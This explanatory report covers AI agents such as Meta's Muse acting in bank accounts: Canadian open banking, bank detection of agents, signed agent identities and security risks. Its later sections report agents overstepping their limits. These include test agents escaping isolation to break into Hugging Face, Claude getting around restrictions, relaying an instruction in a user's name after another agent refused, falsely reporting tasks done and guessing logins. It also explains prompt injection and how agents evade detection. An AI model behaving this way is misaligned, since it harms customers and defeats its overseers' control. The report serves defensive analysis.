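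TD lets customers authorise outside apps to see specific financial information through an API, according to its *Privacy and Security* page. Customers can withdraw that permission in EasyWeb, TD's online banking site. TD advises customers who stop using an app to revoke its access inside the app before deleting it, and to change their banking password. TD evidently expects that some customers have given apps their passwords.

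RBC has an agreement with the aggregator Yodlee that lets clients share their RBC information with more than 1,500 outside apps, according to Wealth Professional's *RBC deepens its digital service commitment with data access partnerships*.

Part of TD's longer record with APIs is in the United States. FF News reported that in 2018 the bank joined the Financial Data Exchange, an industry group that promotes a common standard for sharing data. It signed an agreement in 2020 with Finicity, Mastercard's open banking business in the United States, and joined the Akoya network in 2021 so that its US customers could share data without passwords. These arrangements are weak evidence of what a TD customer in Toronto can connect.

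The larger uncertainty is whether RBC or TD would treat an AI agent like any other app. They built these connections for services such as budgeting tools, and a bank that distrusts agents could ask an aggregator not to pass them data. If the banks did accept agents, a Canadian with $15,000 in a chequing account would be in much the same position as a Citi customer and would still have to make any transfer by hand.

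Customers can also download their statements and give the files to an agent, which then needs no connection to the bank. The information soon goes out of date, but the agent does not have the customer's password and cannot move money.

### Canada's unfinished open banking rules

Canada calls its version of open banking "consumer-driven banking." Parliament passed the first part of the Consumer-Driven Banking Act in 2024. The system is meant to require the largest banks to share a customer's data with an accredited outside firm when the customer asks. The 2024 law made the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada the supervisor, but the federal government proposed moving that role to the Bank of Canada in its November 2025 budget.

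The system was still not in place in the autumn of 2026. Chouiekh described Canada as an outlier among similar economies because it lacked comprehensive rules, and noted that the regulations then under discussion covered only access to data, not the authorisation of payments. The 2025 budget put payments in a later phase, planned for mid-2027.

The first phase would therefore give an agent at most what the large US banks already allow. If Meta or its aggregator obtained accreditation, Muse might be able to read a balance at RBC through a connection that RBC had to provide. The rules would not require RBC to accept a transfer from Muse.

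Many Canadian financial technology companies still rely on screen scraping. Chouiekh reported that this breaks the terms of service at some of the big banks, but that they have generally been reluctant to block it outright because so many customers depend on apps that use it. The federal government wants consumer-driven banking to replace the practice.

The banks tolerate a budgeting app that logs in with a customer's password, but not an AI agent that does the same. They have a reasonable case for treating the two differently, since an agent is harder to predict. But blocking every automated login would also break apps that customers have used for years, so a bank that wants to keep those apps working has to find a way to distinguish them from agents.

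Kevin Andrews, a technology blogger in Newfoundland, argued for open banking when Strickland asked about the bans. He said people should not have to choose between useful financial technology and protecting their banking information, and that services should get only the access they need instead of "the keys to the Kingdom". His argument supports the banks' objection to shared passwords, but it also implies that they should offer customers a better alternative.

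Chouiekh reported that Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, backed a more general call for caution from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. The board urged institutions to strengthen their oversight of AI, and it wants them to verify the identity of AI agents and restrict the agents' access to sensitive information. Neither measure is a ban, and checking an agent's identity is mostly useful to a bank that intends to let some agents in.

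### What happens to a customer who shares a password?

A Canadian who gives an agent a banking password may be breaking a contract. Some big banks' terms prohibit screen scraping, and those terms would probably apply to agents too, because both involve a customer handing over a login. RBC's *Electronic Access Agreement* governs its clients' use of online and mobile banking. Breaking such an agreement could weaken a customer's claim for reimbursement, though it does not automatically make the customer responsible for every later loss.

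RBC also guarantees, in *Always Practice Safe Banking*, that it will repay clients' losses from certain unauthorised transactions, including those where a client can show that they were the victim of fraud or theft, or were coerced by trickery or force. The client must report the problem immediately and cooperate with the investigation. RBC also covers losses caused by its own negligence or its service providers'.

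Suppose an RBC client gives Muse their password, and Muse sends $9,000 to the wrong account. There is no fraud, and RBC is not negligent. Meta probably wouldn't count as one of RBC's service providers either, because the client chose it. The client could argue that they never authorised this transfer, but RBC could reply that the client authorised Muse to act by giving it the password.

The client would have a stronger claim if a criminal had used prompt injection to make Muse send the money. That would be fraud, although the criminal would have tricked the agent rather than the client. RBC might still object that the client had given the agent access to the account.

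RBC's guarantee also covers unauthorised transactions made after a client warns the bank that somebody may know their password. A client who regrets giving Muse a password should therefore tell the bank as well as change the password.

Canadian banks also follow a voluntary code of practice for debit cards. It protects cardholders from losses they could not have prevented, but people who voluntarily disclose their PIN can be liable for the resulting losses. The code covers transactions made with a card and PIN, so it does not clearly cover a transfer that an agent makes through online banking. The customer's agreement with the bank matters more for such a transfer. It was unclear how that agreement would apply to an agent's mistake, so Kazmi and Nielsen had reason to worry about legal liability.

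## Can a bank tell an AI agent from its customer?

A bank can often recognise an AI agent, especially after watching it for a few minutes, but not reliably enough to enforce a ban without also blocking some customers. Working out which company runs the agent is harder. Even a bank that knows the company may be unable to tell whether the customer asked for what the agent is doing.

### What banks reported in October

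On 22 October Mills reported in Axios that major US banks were finding unauthorised outside agents in customers' accounts, generally because the customers had let them in. Some agents had contacted call centres and tried to do things that seemed independent of the customer's instructions. Bank executives described the situation as horrifying. Many banks generally could not tell whether customers had directed what the agents were doing.

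These findings come from unnamed sources. Mills did not report how many agents or accounts were involved, or describe a case in which a customer lost money. Still, agents were very likely getting in, because Schwab and JPMorgan have said on the record that they turn away agents using customers' passwords, and a bank that catches some is probably missing others.

The evidence that agents were acting on their own is weaker. A bank can't know that an agent has departed from its instructions without knowing what they were, and customers give those to Meta or another agent company. An unexpected transfer of $9,000 could be an agent's mistake or what the customer told Muse to do. Mills wrote only that the actions appeared to be independent, and the same sources said that banks often can't tell the difference.

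Morgan Stanley said on the record that it had seen no rogue agents. This doesn't contradict the report, because Mills did not say which banks knew of unauthorised access. The statement covers only Morgan Stanley, and its reliability depends on how well the bank detects agents, since a bank that mistook every agent for a customer would also see none.

### Is it a program, whose is it, and did the customer ask?

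Suppose a bank receives a valid login to the account with $15,000 in checking, then a request to send $9,000 to a savings account elsewhere. The bank would want to know whether a program is making the request, who runs that program, and whether the customer asked for the transfer.

A bank that detects a program logging in still knows little about whether to allow the login. The program could be Muse, a criminal's script trying out stolen passwords, or an old budgeting app that the bank has tolerated for years. A person at the keyboard could also be a thief typing in a stolen password.

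A bank that identifies the program as Muse may still not know whether the customer asked for a transfer. The customer may have told Muse to move the money, or may only have asked where savings earn more. Someone who stole the password might also be using Muse. The login and clicks would look similar in all three cases, but the bank should allow the transfer only in the first.

A bank can sometimes find out what the customer wants without detecting the agent, by showing the customer the amount and recipient in its own app and asking for approval. This works whether a person or a program filled in the payment form. Bank of America wants something similar, with a person approving money that leaves an account. But the check depends on the customer reading the request, and it doesn't stop an agent that only views the account.

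### What a bank can observe

The first signals come from the device and the network. A website receives the visitor's internet address and the name of the browser. Once the page's scripts run, they can also collect details such as the screen, fonts and graphics hardware. These signals make it easy to detect a simple program that only imitates a browser. An agent is much harder to detect this way because it usually controls a real browser, often one that millions of people use.

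In *How Agents Show Up*, Loosemore (2026) tested this with Muse on a website that gives British bin collection dates. Across five browser sessions, Muse never identified itself, its internet addresses looked like those of ordinary homes, and Loosemore's first rule for spotting agents missed it. The site could recognise Muse only after the page's scripts had run, when Muse's graphics information differed from that of every human device in the test, and after Muse had started clicking and typing. The test used one Muse account over three days, so Muse may look different elsewhere or after an update.

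Typing and pointer movements are often more revealing. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reports that seven agents moved the pointer straight to whatever they clicked, while people left a continuous trail. People also typed more slowly and less evenly than the agents, some of which inserted text all at once. But a login page gives a bank little of this data, because it has only two boxes and a button, and many customers let a password manager fill in the boxes.

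A bank can also look at patterns across a session, such as which pages the visitor opens, in what order and how quickly. It has an advantage over most websites because it may have years of records of how each customer banks. A customer who usually checks one balance on a phone, and suddenly opens every statement from a new computer, would stand out. But that customer may just have bought a new computer, and an agent that pays the customer's usual bills might not stand out.

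These signals are even weaker when the agent has valid credentials. Banks have traditionally treated a correct password and a code sent to the customer's phone as good evidence that the customer is present. If the customer has shared both with an agent, they show only that the customer was involved at some point. An agent that phones the bank may also know the answers to the security questions.

Meta did not initially make agents easy to distinguish from their users. Manic (2026) reported in *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* that Meta's engineering post describes Muse's browsing as the user's own activity. That description is reasonable in that Muse works for the user, but it leaves a bank to find out that software is doing the browsing.

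Security firms recognise a good deal of Muse's traffic. Southern (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* that Muse was sending most of the agent requests one firm observed in November. Most agent requests in the firm's data went to product and search pages, and few reached a checkout. The firm could count only the agents it recognised, so the number it missed is unknown.

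### How accurate are the detectors?

Several research teams measured the detection of AI agents in 2026, using test websites or public ones, not banks' sites. Most reported excellent results under favourable conditions.

Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, built a website where visitors booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. They ran each of the seven agents 1,000 times and recorded 546 sessions by 56 students. Their detector, FP-Agent, identified the agents and the people from their behaviour with an F1 score above 0.99 out of 1. F1 combines the share of a group's members that a detector finds with the share of its identifications of that group that are correct.

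When the team trained the detector on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. That score also counts mistaking one agent for another as an error, so it doesn't show how many agents passed as people. Adding browser details brought the score back above 0.93. Banks may see lower scores, because the students used their own computers while the agents ran on the researchers' machines or in the cloud. An agent running on a customer's own laptop could share many of that customer's browser details.

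Detection may also come too late. FP-Agent needed about three minutes of behaviour to reach its best accuracy, or one minute if it could use browser details too. The agents typically finished their tasks within three minutes. A bank that waited until it was confident might identify an agent just as it was completing a transfer. The bank would do better to check again before money leaves the account than to rely on one decision at login.

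Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in *Whose Agent Are You?*, which compared six agents with 30 people and three web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically). Their system made no errors in telling agents from people when it used each visitor's whole session. With network signals alone, it did much worse and could not separate Google's Gemini agent from rivals with nearly identical connections. With all its signals, its F1 score was just above 60% after only three requests to the website.

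A detector also needs the right categories. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four detectors to sort visitors into humans and bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions by an AI agent. Three detectors each classified between 30% and 39% of the sessions as human. The fourth caught them all, though the researchers thought this was a coincidence. When they added a separate category for agents, their detectors caught every session. This is encouraging for banks that can retrain their systems, but all the sessions came from one set-up, with Anthropic's Claude controlling a Chrome browser.

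The number of people in these studies matters as much as the number of agents, because a bank has to know how often it will stop a real customer. Kang and colleagues' perfect result covered 30 people. A detector that wrongly flagged almost one person in ten would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in a group that small. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) covered 720 visits to shopping pages, but only 12 of the visitors were people. The others were three agent set-ups and six ordinary bots. Four detectors averaged 95.8% accuracy on tasks not used in training, so they misclassified roughly one visit in 24.

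Choudhary and colleagues had far more human data, though it came from people solving the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Their detectors mistook no people for agents but mistook about 1% for ordinary bots. A bank that blocked both agents and bots would have blocked those people too. The researchers simulated the bots and designed some to resemble people, so the rate at a real bank could be higher or lower.

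Working out whose agent has arrived is harder still. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the language model behind an agent from its actions on Wikipedia and Amazon. Their F1 scores for individual models ranged from 45% to 96% across the 14 they tested. A detector trained on one kind of agent software did little better than guessing when the same models ran on another. Training on both recovered much of the accuracy, but models missing from the training data remained hard to recognise.

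Even a correct answer would identify only the model, not the company responsible for the agent, since many companies can build agents on the same model.

Commercial tools may also perform worse than research systems. Wang and colleagues tested the same seven agents against the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. The controls fully blocked only one, Meta's Manus, and the other six completed their tasks. Large banks can buy better protection, so the test is a poor guide to what JPMorgan or Schwab can detect. But Manus was probably blocked because it identified itself, and controls that mainly stop such agents give other companies a reason not to identify theirs.

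### What small error rates mean for customers

A detector that classifies most visitors correctly can still stop more people than AI agents. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 logins, 1% of them by agents, and its detector catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. It would stop 9,500 agents and 9,900 people. These figures are invented, though the 1% error rate is close to what Choudhary and colleagues found for people mistaken for bots.

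| Who is logging in | Logins | Flagged as agents | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| People | 990,000 | 9,900 | 980,100 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 19,400 | 980,600 |

Only 9,500 of the 19,400 flags, or 49%, are correct. The other 9,900 are logins by people, who outnumber agents so heavily that wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false flags. If the bank refused every flagged login, it would turn away 9,900 people and 9,500 agents, and another 500 agents would still get in.

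When agents are rarer, a larger share of the flags are wrong. If agents made up 0.1% of logins, the same detector would correctly flag 950 agents and wrongly flag 9,990 people, so fewer than one flag in eleven would be correct. Schwab's reports of dozens of attempts a week suggest that agents are still rare at some institutions. Wrongly flagging fewer people would help much more than catching the few agents the detector misses. With agents at 1% of logins and only 0.1% of people wrongly flagged, about 91% of the flags would be correct.

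A customer wrongly flagged as an agent could be unable to pay rent or check whether their salary has arrived. This might happen to the same customers repeatedly, because whatever made them look like an agent will probably still be there the next time they log in.

People who use assistive software are at particular risk of being mistaken for agents. A blind person using a screen reader may navigate by keyboard and leave no pointer trail, and someone who dictates may enter a whole line at once. Both resemble behaviour that researchers use to recognise agents. The studies don't show how often detectors would make this mistake. Wang and colleagues recruited only undergraduates and acknowledged that this group doesn't represent the full range of human behaviour. The people in Choudhary and colleagues' data were all solving puzzles with a mouse.

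A bank can reduce the damage by running further checks on flagged customers instead of refusing them. It could let a flagged customer see balances but ask them to confirm a transfer, or offer a phone line for people its detector keeps stopping. The extra checks also need to be accessible, since a visual puzzle would exclude a blind customer. How strict the bank should be depends partly on how much harm a wrong action could do.

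Mills reported that banks were also planning for "the day after" a serious incident, including how to secure accounts and restore customers' access quickly. Those plans could also help after ordinary mistakes, because a customer whom the detector has locked out needs to get back in whether or not an agent was involved.

### Agents that identify themselves

Banks would have to guess less if agents identified themselves. A group of large banks has endorsed the general idea in a set of principles for AI agents in commerce. The first principle, quoted by Loosemore (2026) in *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?*, is that everyone involved in a transaction should know when an agent is helping with it and for whom the agent is acting.

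Any program can call itself Muse, so a name alone would not be enough. The main technical proposal, Web Bot Auth, uses cryptographic signatures to make the name hard to fake. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes how it works. The agent's operator creates two linked digital keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a fixed location on its web domain. The agent signs each request to a website with the private key, and the website fetches the public key to check the signature. If the signature is valid, the request came from someone who controls the private key.

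If Meta signed every request from Muse, a bank could recognise Muse as soon as it arrived, without waiting to see how it typed. The bank could also reject any unsigned program that claimed to be Muse. Customers browsing for themselves would not need to sign anything, but the bank would still have to look for agents among unsigned requests, because other companies might not sign their agents' requests.

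Cloudflare has led the work. Meunier (2025) presented two early drafts in May 2025 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. By June 2026 the proposal had authors from Cloudflare and Google. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) aims to let websites verify automated visitors "with confidence". The IETF adopted the proposal as a working group draft on 1 September. The resulting document, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (IETF, 2026), specifies how an operator publishes its keys and how an agent tells a website where to find them. It is still a draft, so details could change.

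Meta seems to be trying out signatures on its Muse agent's requests. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Jérôme Segura, who leads threat research at the bot-detection company DataDome, noticed them on some requests from around 12 October. That was about a day before Dimon said JPMorgan would keep outside agents out, so Meta can't have started in response. Meta had not announced the change. By 30 October only a relatively small number of Muse's requests carried signatures, and Segura said websites still needed other detection methods. DataDome has added support for checking Meta's signatures.

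Because Meta signs only some requests, a bank can learn very little from a missing signature. An unsigned request could come from a customer, a criminal or Muse. The signatures will become much more useful if Meta signs every request and says so publicly.

Participation is voluntary, and the October bans make it less attractive because an agent that identifies itself to a bank with a blanket ban can expect to be refused. Banks could change this by giving identified agents something that hidden ones don't get, such as read-only access. Loosemore's October test gives some reason to think agents would cooperate. Given a free choice, Muse used the bin website's API instead of its browser, and it identified itself there when asked. But a bin website has no reason to turn Muse away, so Meta might be less willing to identify Muse to a bank that would refuse it.

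Signatures also leave much of the bank's problem unsolved. Xu and Li point out that a valid signature confirms the operator's claimed identity but does not show that a language model is doing the work. An ordinary script with access to the key could also send signed requests. For a bank, this matters less than knowing which company to hold responsible. A more serious problem is that Meta's signature would be just as valid on a transfer Muse had misunderstood as on one the customer had requested.

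Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for secure logins, wants credentials that would fill this gap. He told Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, that they would let an agent prove that a particular, verified person had authorised it to do specific things within set limits, and would leave a record for auditors. He thinks banks are right to limit or exclude agents until such credentials exist. The credentials depend on people having a trustworthy digital identity, which many Swedes and Norwegians already use for banking. The US government has left digital identity to the states, and only some of them offer digital driving licences.

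## How risky is it to let an agent act in an account?

By early December 2026, there appeared to be no documented case of a customer losing money because a personal AI agent acted in their bank account. Mills's sources were alarmed, but Mills described no loss. Coverage in November was still about what could happen. In *AI agents could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks*, for example, Barrett and Olinger (2026) reported experts' advice that people need safeguards, limits and oversight to prevent costly mistakes. Some losses may have gone unreported, because banks often can't tell that an agent made a payment, and a customer whose agent paid the wrong person might get the money back without the case becoming public.

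The lack of documented losses is weak evidence that agents are safe. Muse had been available for less than three months, few people seem to have used it in their accounts, and several large banks were turning agents away. Incidents outside banking and tests of agents give a better idea of the risk.

### Stolen passwords

A company that stores many customers' bank passwords is an attractive target because a thief who breaks into its password store could get into accounts at many banks, rather than the one account that tricking a single customer would open. The thief may need more than a password, since banks often send a one-time code to the customer's phone. An intruder who also controlled the agent might get around the code if the agent was already signed in or could read the customer's messages.

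Meta keeps passwords where Muse can't read them, but that is less useful against someone who breaks into the password store itself.

Criminals already use AI agents to steal payment details in bulk. Hong described a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, about three open-source agents that allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. The case doesn't show how well Meta protects passwords, but it suggests that a large store of bank logins would attract capable attackers.

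A stolen access token is usually less harmful than a stolen password, because it grants limited access and the bank can cancel it. The risk of theft is therefore mainly an argument against sharing credentials, and a much weaker one against agents that connect through an API.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because a language model reads both the customer's request and the contents of a web page as text, and can mistake the page's text for the customer's request. Suppose the customer with $15,000 in checking asks an agent to compare savings rates, and a page it reads contains hidden instructions to send money to a particular account. If the agent treats those instructions as its own and has transactional access, it may try to make the transfer.

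Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has pointed out that every web page, embedded document and advertisement an agent reads could carry such instructions. Even a bank's own transaction list includes text written by other people, such as the message attached to a payment.

The best evidence on how often these attacks work comes from *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team, from the AI search company Perplexity and two US universities, collected more than 32,000 real injections from web pages that a working browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept the injections unchanged but rewrote the surrounding pages to protect people's privacy.

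They then gave seven agents 1,024 tasks on these pages. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of tasks, depending on the agent. When an injection failed, an automated attacker rewrote the text based on what the agent had done and tried again, up to 64 attempts in all. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five.

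The lower figures are a reasonable guide to attacks not tailored to a particular agent. The higher ones apply when an attacker can watch the agent fail and try again. A criminal can't normally watch a stranger's agent, but could subscribe to the same service and practise on it.

Attacks that required the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, succeeded less often than attacks that only altered its answer. Against GPT-5.5, the rewritten injections succeeded on 29% of the tasks that required a change and 81% of the others. Against Claude Sonnet 5, they succeeded on 8% and 41%. An unwanted transfer would be a change, so the lower figure for each model is closer to the risk of losing money directly.

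Safeguards that companies add around the model seem to help a great deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, describes 110 browser scenarios with ten attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded. None succeeded once Anthropic turned on two safeguards, one that checks incoming text for planted instructions and one that checks the agent's actions before they happen.

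This result is encouraging, but it comes from a company testing its own product. The attackers also developed their injections against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the new one. The test was small, with only 110 scenarios. If attacks worked in 2% of such scenarios, there would still be about an 11% chance that none would work in a test of that size.

Tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, had a similar result. Prompt injection attacks in 129 browser scenarios had a success rate of 0% with safeguards and 3.7% without them, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to the same article.

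Some tests have found very little risk even without added safeguards. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried handwritten attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, using websites that included a mock bank and a mock shop. None of 140 attempts worked. Saban excluded two apparent successes, in which the agent had only stopped early while checking a bank balance, because the correct balance had changed during the experiment.

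| Test | Agents | Attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Seven agents | Real injections, unchanged | 0.49–4% of tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | The same seven | Rewritten after each failure, up to 64 attempts | 31–95% of tasks |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1, without safeguards | Developed against an older Claude model | 2.64% of attempts |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1, with safeguards | The same attacks | 0% of attempts |
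| Saban | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Handwritten | 0 of 140 attempts |

The results differ mostly because the attackers put in different amounts of effort. Saban's automated attacker failed too, but it had only five attempts at each target and cost about $10 to run. Chen and colleagues' attacker had far more attempts and better information about why each one had failed. A criminal hoping to empty bank accounts would have good reason to spend more than Saban did.

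A model that resists attacks in a browser may also be vulnerable elsewhere. When the two models that withstood all of Saban's browser attacks worked as coding agents, handwritten attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to 79% of the time against GPT-5.4. Saban concluded that companies had trained the models specifically against browser attacks.

Some companies' agents resist attacks much better than others. The security firm Gray Swan tested models with 1,804 attacks that had worked in public competitions, some of them meant to cause unintended financial transactions. In the results Anthropic published, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1% chance of success against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the strongest model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the rest.

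Models are quickly getting better at resisting attacks. In February, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 as it controlled a computer screen had a 57.1% chance of succeeding within 200 attempts, even with safeguards, VentureBeat reported. In September, an attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 14 similar scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The two tests may have differed, but the gap in results is large. The September figures are already one version old, since a newer model came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

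Meta, like Anthropic, has separate programs check what its agent reads and does. Chen and colleagues' results support that design. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model classified the page as an attack when they asked it separately. But the checks also raise false alarms. GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model at spotting injections, flagged about one harmless page in seven. A small detector that the team trained flagged between 1% and 7% of them. Meta's executives already worry that users will give approval carelessly, and asking users about every false alarm would make that more likely.

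Neither Saban nor Chen and colleagues tested Muse, so their figures can't show how often an attack on it would succeed.

### Ordinary mistakes

An agent can also lose money when nobody is attacking it. It might confuse two payees with similar names, misplace a decimal point, or pay a bill twice because the bank's page was slow to confirm the first payment.

In Saban's experiments, whether an agent completed its task depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed none of the multi-step tasks because it kept clicking the same place on the screen. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, completed one in 20. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed its task in all 24 runs of one experiment.

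That is a good result, but 24 runs are far too few to show that an agent can make payments reliably. An agent that failed one time in ten would still have about an 8% chance of completing all 24. A bank would need about 3,000 payments without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in 1,000. The tests also used mock websites, where completing a form is easier than dealing with a real bank's security checks, error messages and changing menus.

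An agent that fails to finish a task can make things worse by reporting that it has. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 did this less often than earlier Claude models. A false report that the rent has been paid could do as much harm as a payment to the wrong person, because the customer has no reason to check until the landlord complains.

Even with a small error rate, the risk of a mistake grows as an agent makes more payments. Suppose an agent makes 20 payments a month and gets one in 1,000 wrong, a rate invented for illustration. If mistakes are independent, the chance that all 240 payments in a year are right is 0.999^240, or about 79%, so the customer has about a 21% chance of at least one wrong payment.

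The chance of at least one wrong payment would be about 91% with an error rate of one in 100, and about 2.4% with a rate of one in 10,000. A customer who checked each payment and caught nine out of ten mistakes would cut the original rate of one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Approval is therefore very useful if people read what they approve.

If a million of a bank's customers used this agent, it would make about 240,000 wrong payments a year at the same rate. Many would be small or easy to reverse, but the bank would have to investigate complaints about them.

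### Agents that go beyond their instructions

Sometimes an agent understands the request but does more than the user wanted. For example, a customer might ask only where savings earn more, and the agent might open an account. An agent may also treat a refusal as a problem to solve, as Muse seemed to do when it kept trying to get into OCBC.

Shortly before Dimon spoke of "rogue agents", several AI companies disclosed serious incidents of this kind. Hong connected the remark to reports that agents had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, including a Medicare statistics service.

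The best-known incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they found a way onto the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They did it to steal the answers to the test, according to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that the agents had also used passwords or keys that other organisations had left exposed.

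Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems. It disclosed them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and had found a fourth such case by the time it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* in September 2026. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

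The rate was much higher in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

These tests make the agents look more dangerous than ordinary use would. The testers asked the models to break into something and switched off safeguards that would normally hinder them. A Muse user asks for something like a bill payment, and Meta's safeguards stay on. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack. So nine in 43 is not the chance that an agent will misbehave in a bank account.

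But an agent in a bank account is also dangerous in a way the test agents weren't, because the customer has already given it the password and it doesn't need to find a software flaw. One unwanted click could move money. No team of researchers reviews its work afterwards, and even with such a team, Anthropic took until August to find one break-in from January.

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October are more relevant to banking because they involved ordinary actions on websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal impact and were much less serious than the break-ins. But customers also make bank transfers through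 website forms, and a transfer submitted by mistake could have a much larger effect.

Anthropic monitored Fable 5.1 in tests and in use by its own staff, and found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses, usually to finish what the user had asked for. A single banking task might take dozens of responses, so the rate per task could be higher.

One of these cases gives another reason why a bank might want to ask the customer directly instead of relying on an agent's word. Fable 5.1 asked a second agent to post a review of computer code. The second agent refused because the user had not given the instruction directly. Fable 5.1 then started another agent and gave it the instruction in the user's name. An agent that did this at a bank could report that a customer had approved a transfer when the customer had not.

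Training can also reinforce bad behavior by accident. Anthropic found that some of its training tasks had rewarded the model for guessing login details, and that the model then guessed them in other tasks too. The company removed those tasks from later training. The finding gives banks a specific reason to worry that an agent might guess when a login fails.

### Fraudsters posing as a customer's agent

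A fraudster with a stolen password can already log in, but agents could make them harder to notice. If thousands of customers use agents, the bank has to either ignore some of its usual warning signs, such as a new computer or very fast typing, or stop many legitimate users. A fraudster could also phone the bank with a synthetic voice and claim to be the customer's agent.

Criminals could also offer fake agents. An app that looked like Muse could ask for a customer's bank login and steal it. The customer might not be suspicious, because real agents ask for logins too.

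The evidence for this danger is indirect. The bank executive told Mills that it was hard to know whether a customer had authorised an agent, and a fraudster could exploit that uncertainty. The theft of 600,000 card records suggests that criminals can run their own agents. Neither the executive's remark nor the theft shows how often anyone has posed as a customer's agent.

A fraudster might also try to deceive a real agent by pretending to be its user. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards, was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. So newer models are not always more careful about whose instructions they follow.

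### People make mistakes too

Banks let people make their own transfers even though people mistype account numbers and fall for scams. In 2024, before Muse existed, Americans reported losing about $12.5 billion to fraud, including about $2 billion sent by bank transfer or similar payment, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. If agents made no more mistakes than their users, it would be hard to justify banning them for safety alone.

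But a bank can't tell from these totals whether agents are safer than people. It would need to compare the share of payments that go wrong with and without an agent, for similar customers and payments. The fraud total also includes many kinds of scam that don't involve a customer's bank login.

Agents could prevent some losses. An agent might compare the account number on an invoice with last month's and notice a change that a busy or tired person could easily miss. But a customer with an agent can still be deceived over the phone, so the agent's weaknesses partly add to the customer's own.

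The strongest reason for banks to treat agents differently is that many of them could fail at once. A flaw in Muse could affect everyone who uses it on the same day, whereas a customer who mistypes a number doesn't affect other customers. Anthropic gives the example of a single malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, which takes control of every vulnerable agent that summarises it. Different companies' agents may also share weaknesses. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the attacker eventually succeeded against all seven agents on 28% of the tasks, though it had to tailor its text to each agent.

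### How much does read-only access help?

Read-only access removes the most obvious danger. If an agent's token doesn't cover transfers, the agent can't send money from the account through that connection, even if it makes a mistake or is manipulated by a prompt injection. The agent doesn't hold the bank password either, so a thief who breaks into the agent company can't steal the password there.

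JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026) made a similar argument in March, months before the bank restricted outside agents. It recommended lighter controls for "confined, read-only agents" and much stronger ones for agents that read material from untrusted sources, have access to sensitive data and can also act on the outside world. An agent with all three can read a malicious instruction, find something worth stealing and send it to the attacker.

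Even with a read-only bank connection, Muse may still be able to read any web page, see the customer's balances through Plaid, and send emails or fill in forms elsewhere. The read-only token stops it from moving money at the bank, but not from passing on what it has learned. A list of transactions can reveal where someone works, which doctor they visit and when they are paid. A scammer could use those details to make a convincing phone call. Meta's Sentinel is supposed to catch such leaks, so the customer's privacy depends on how well it works.

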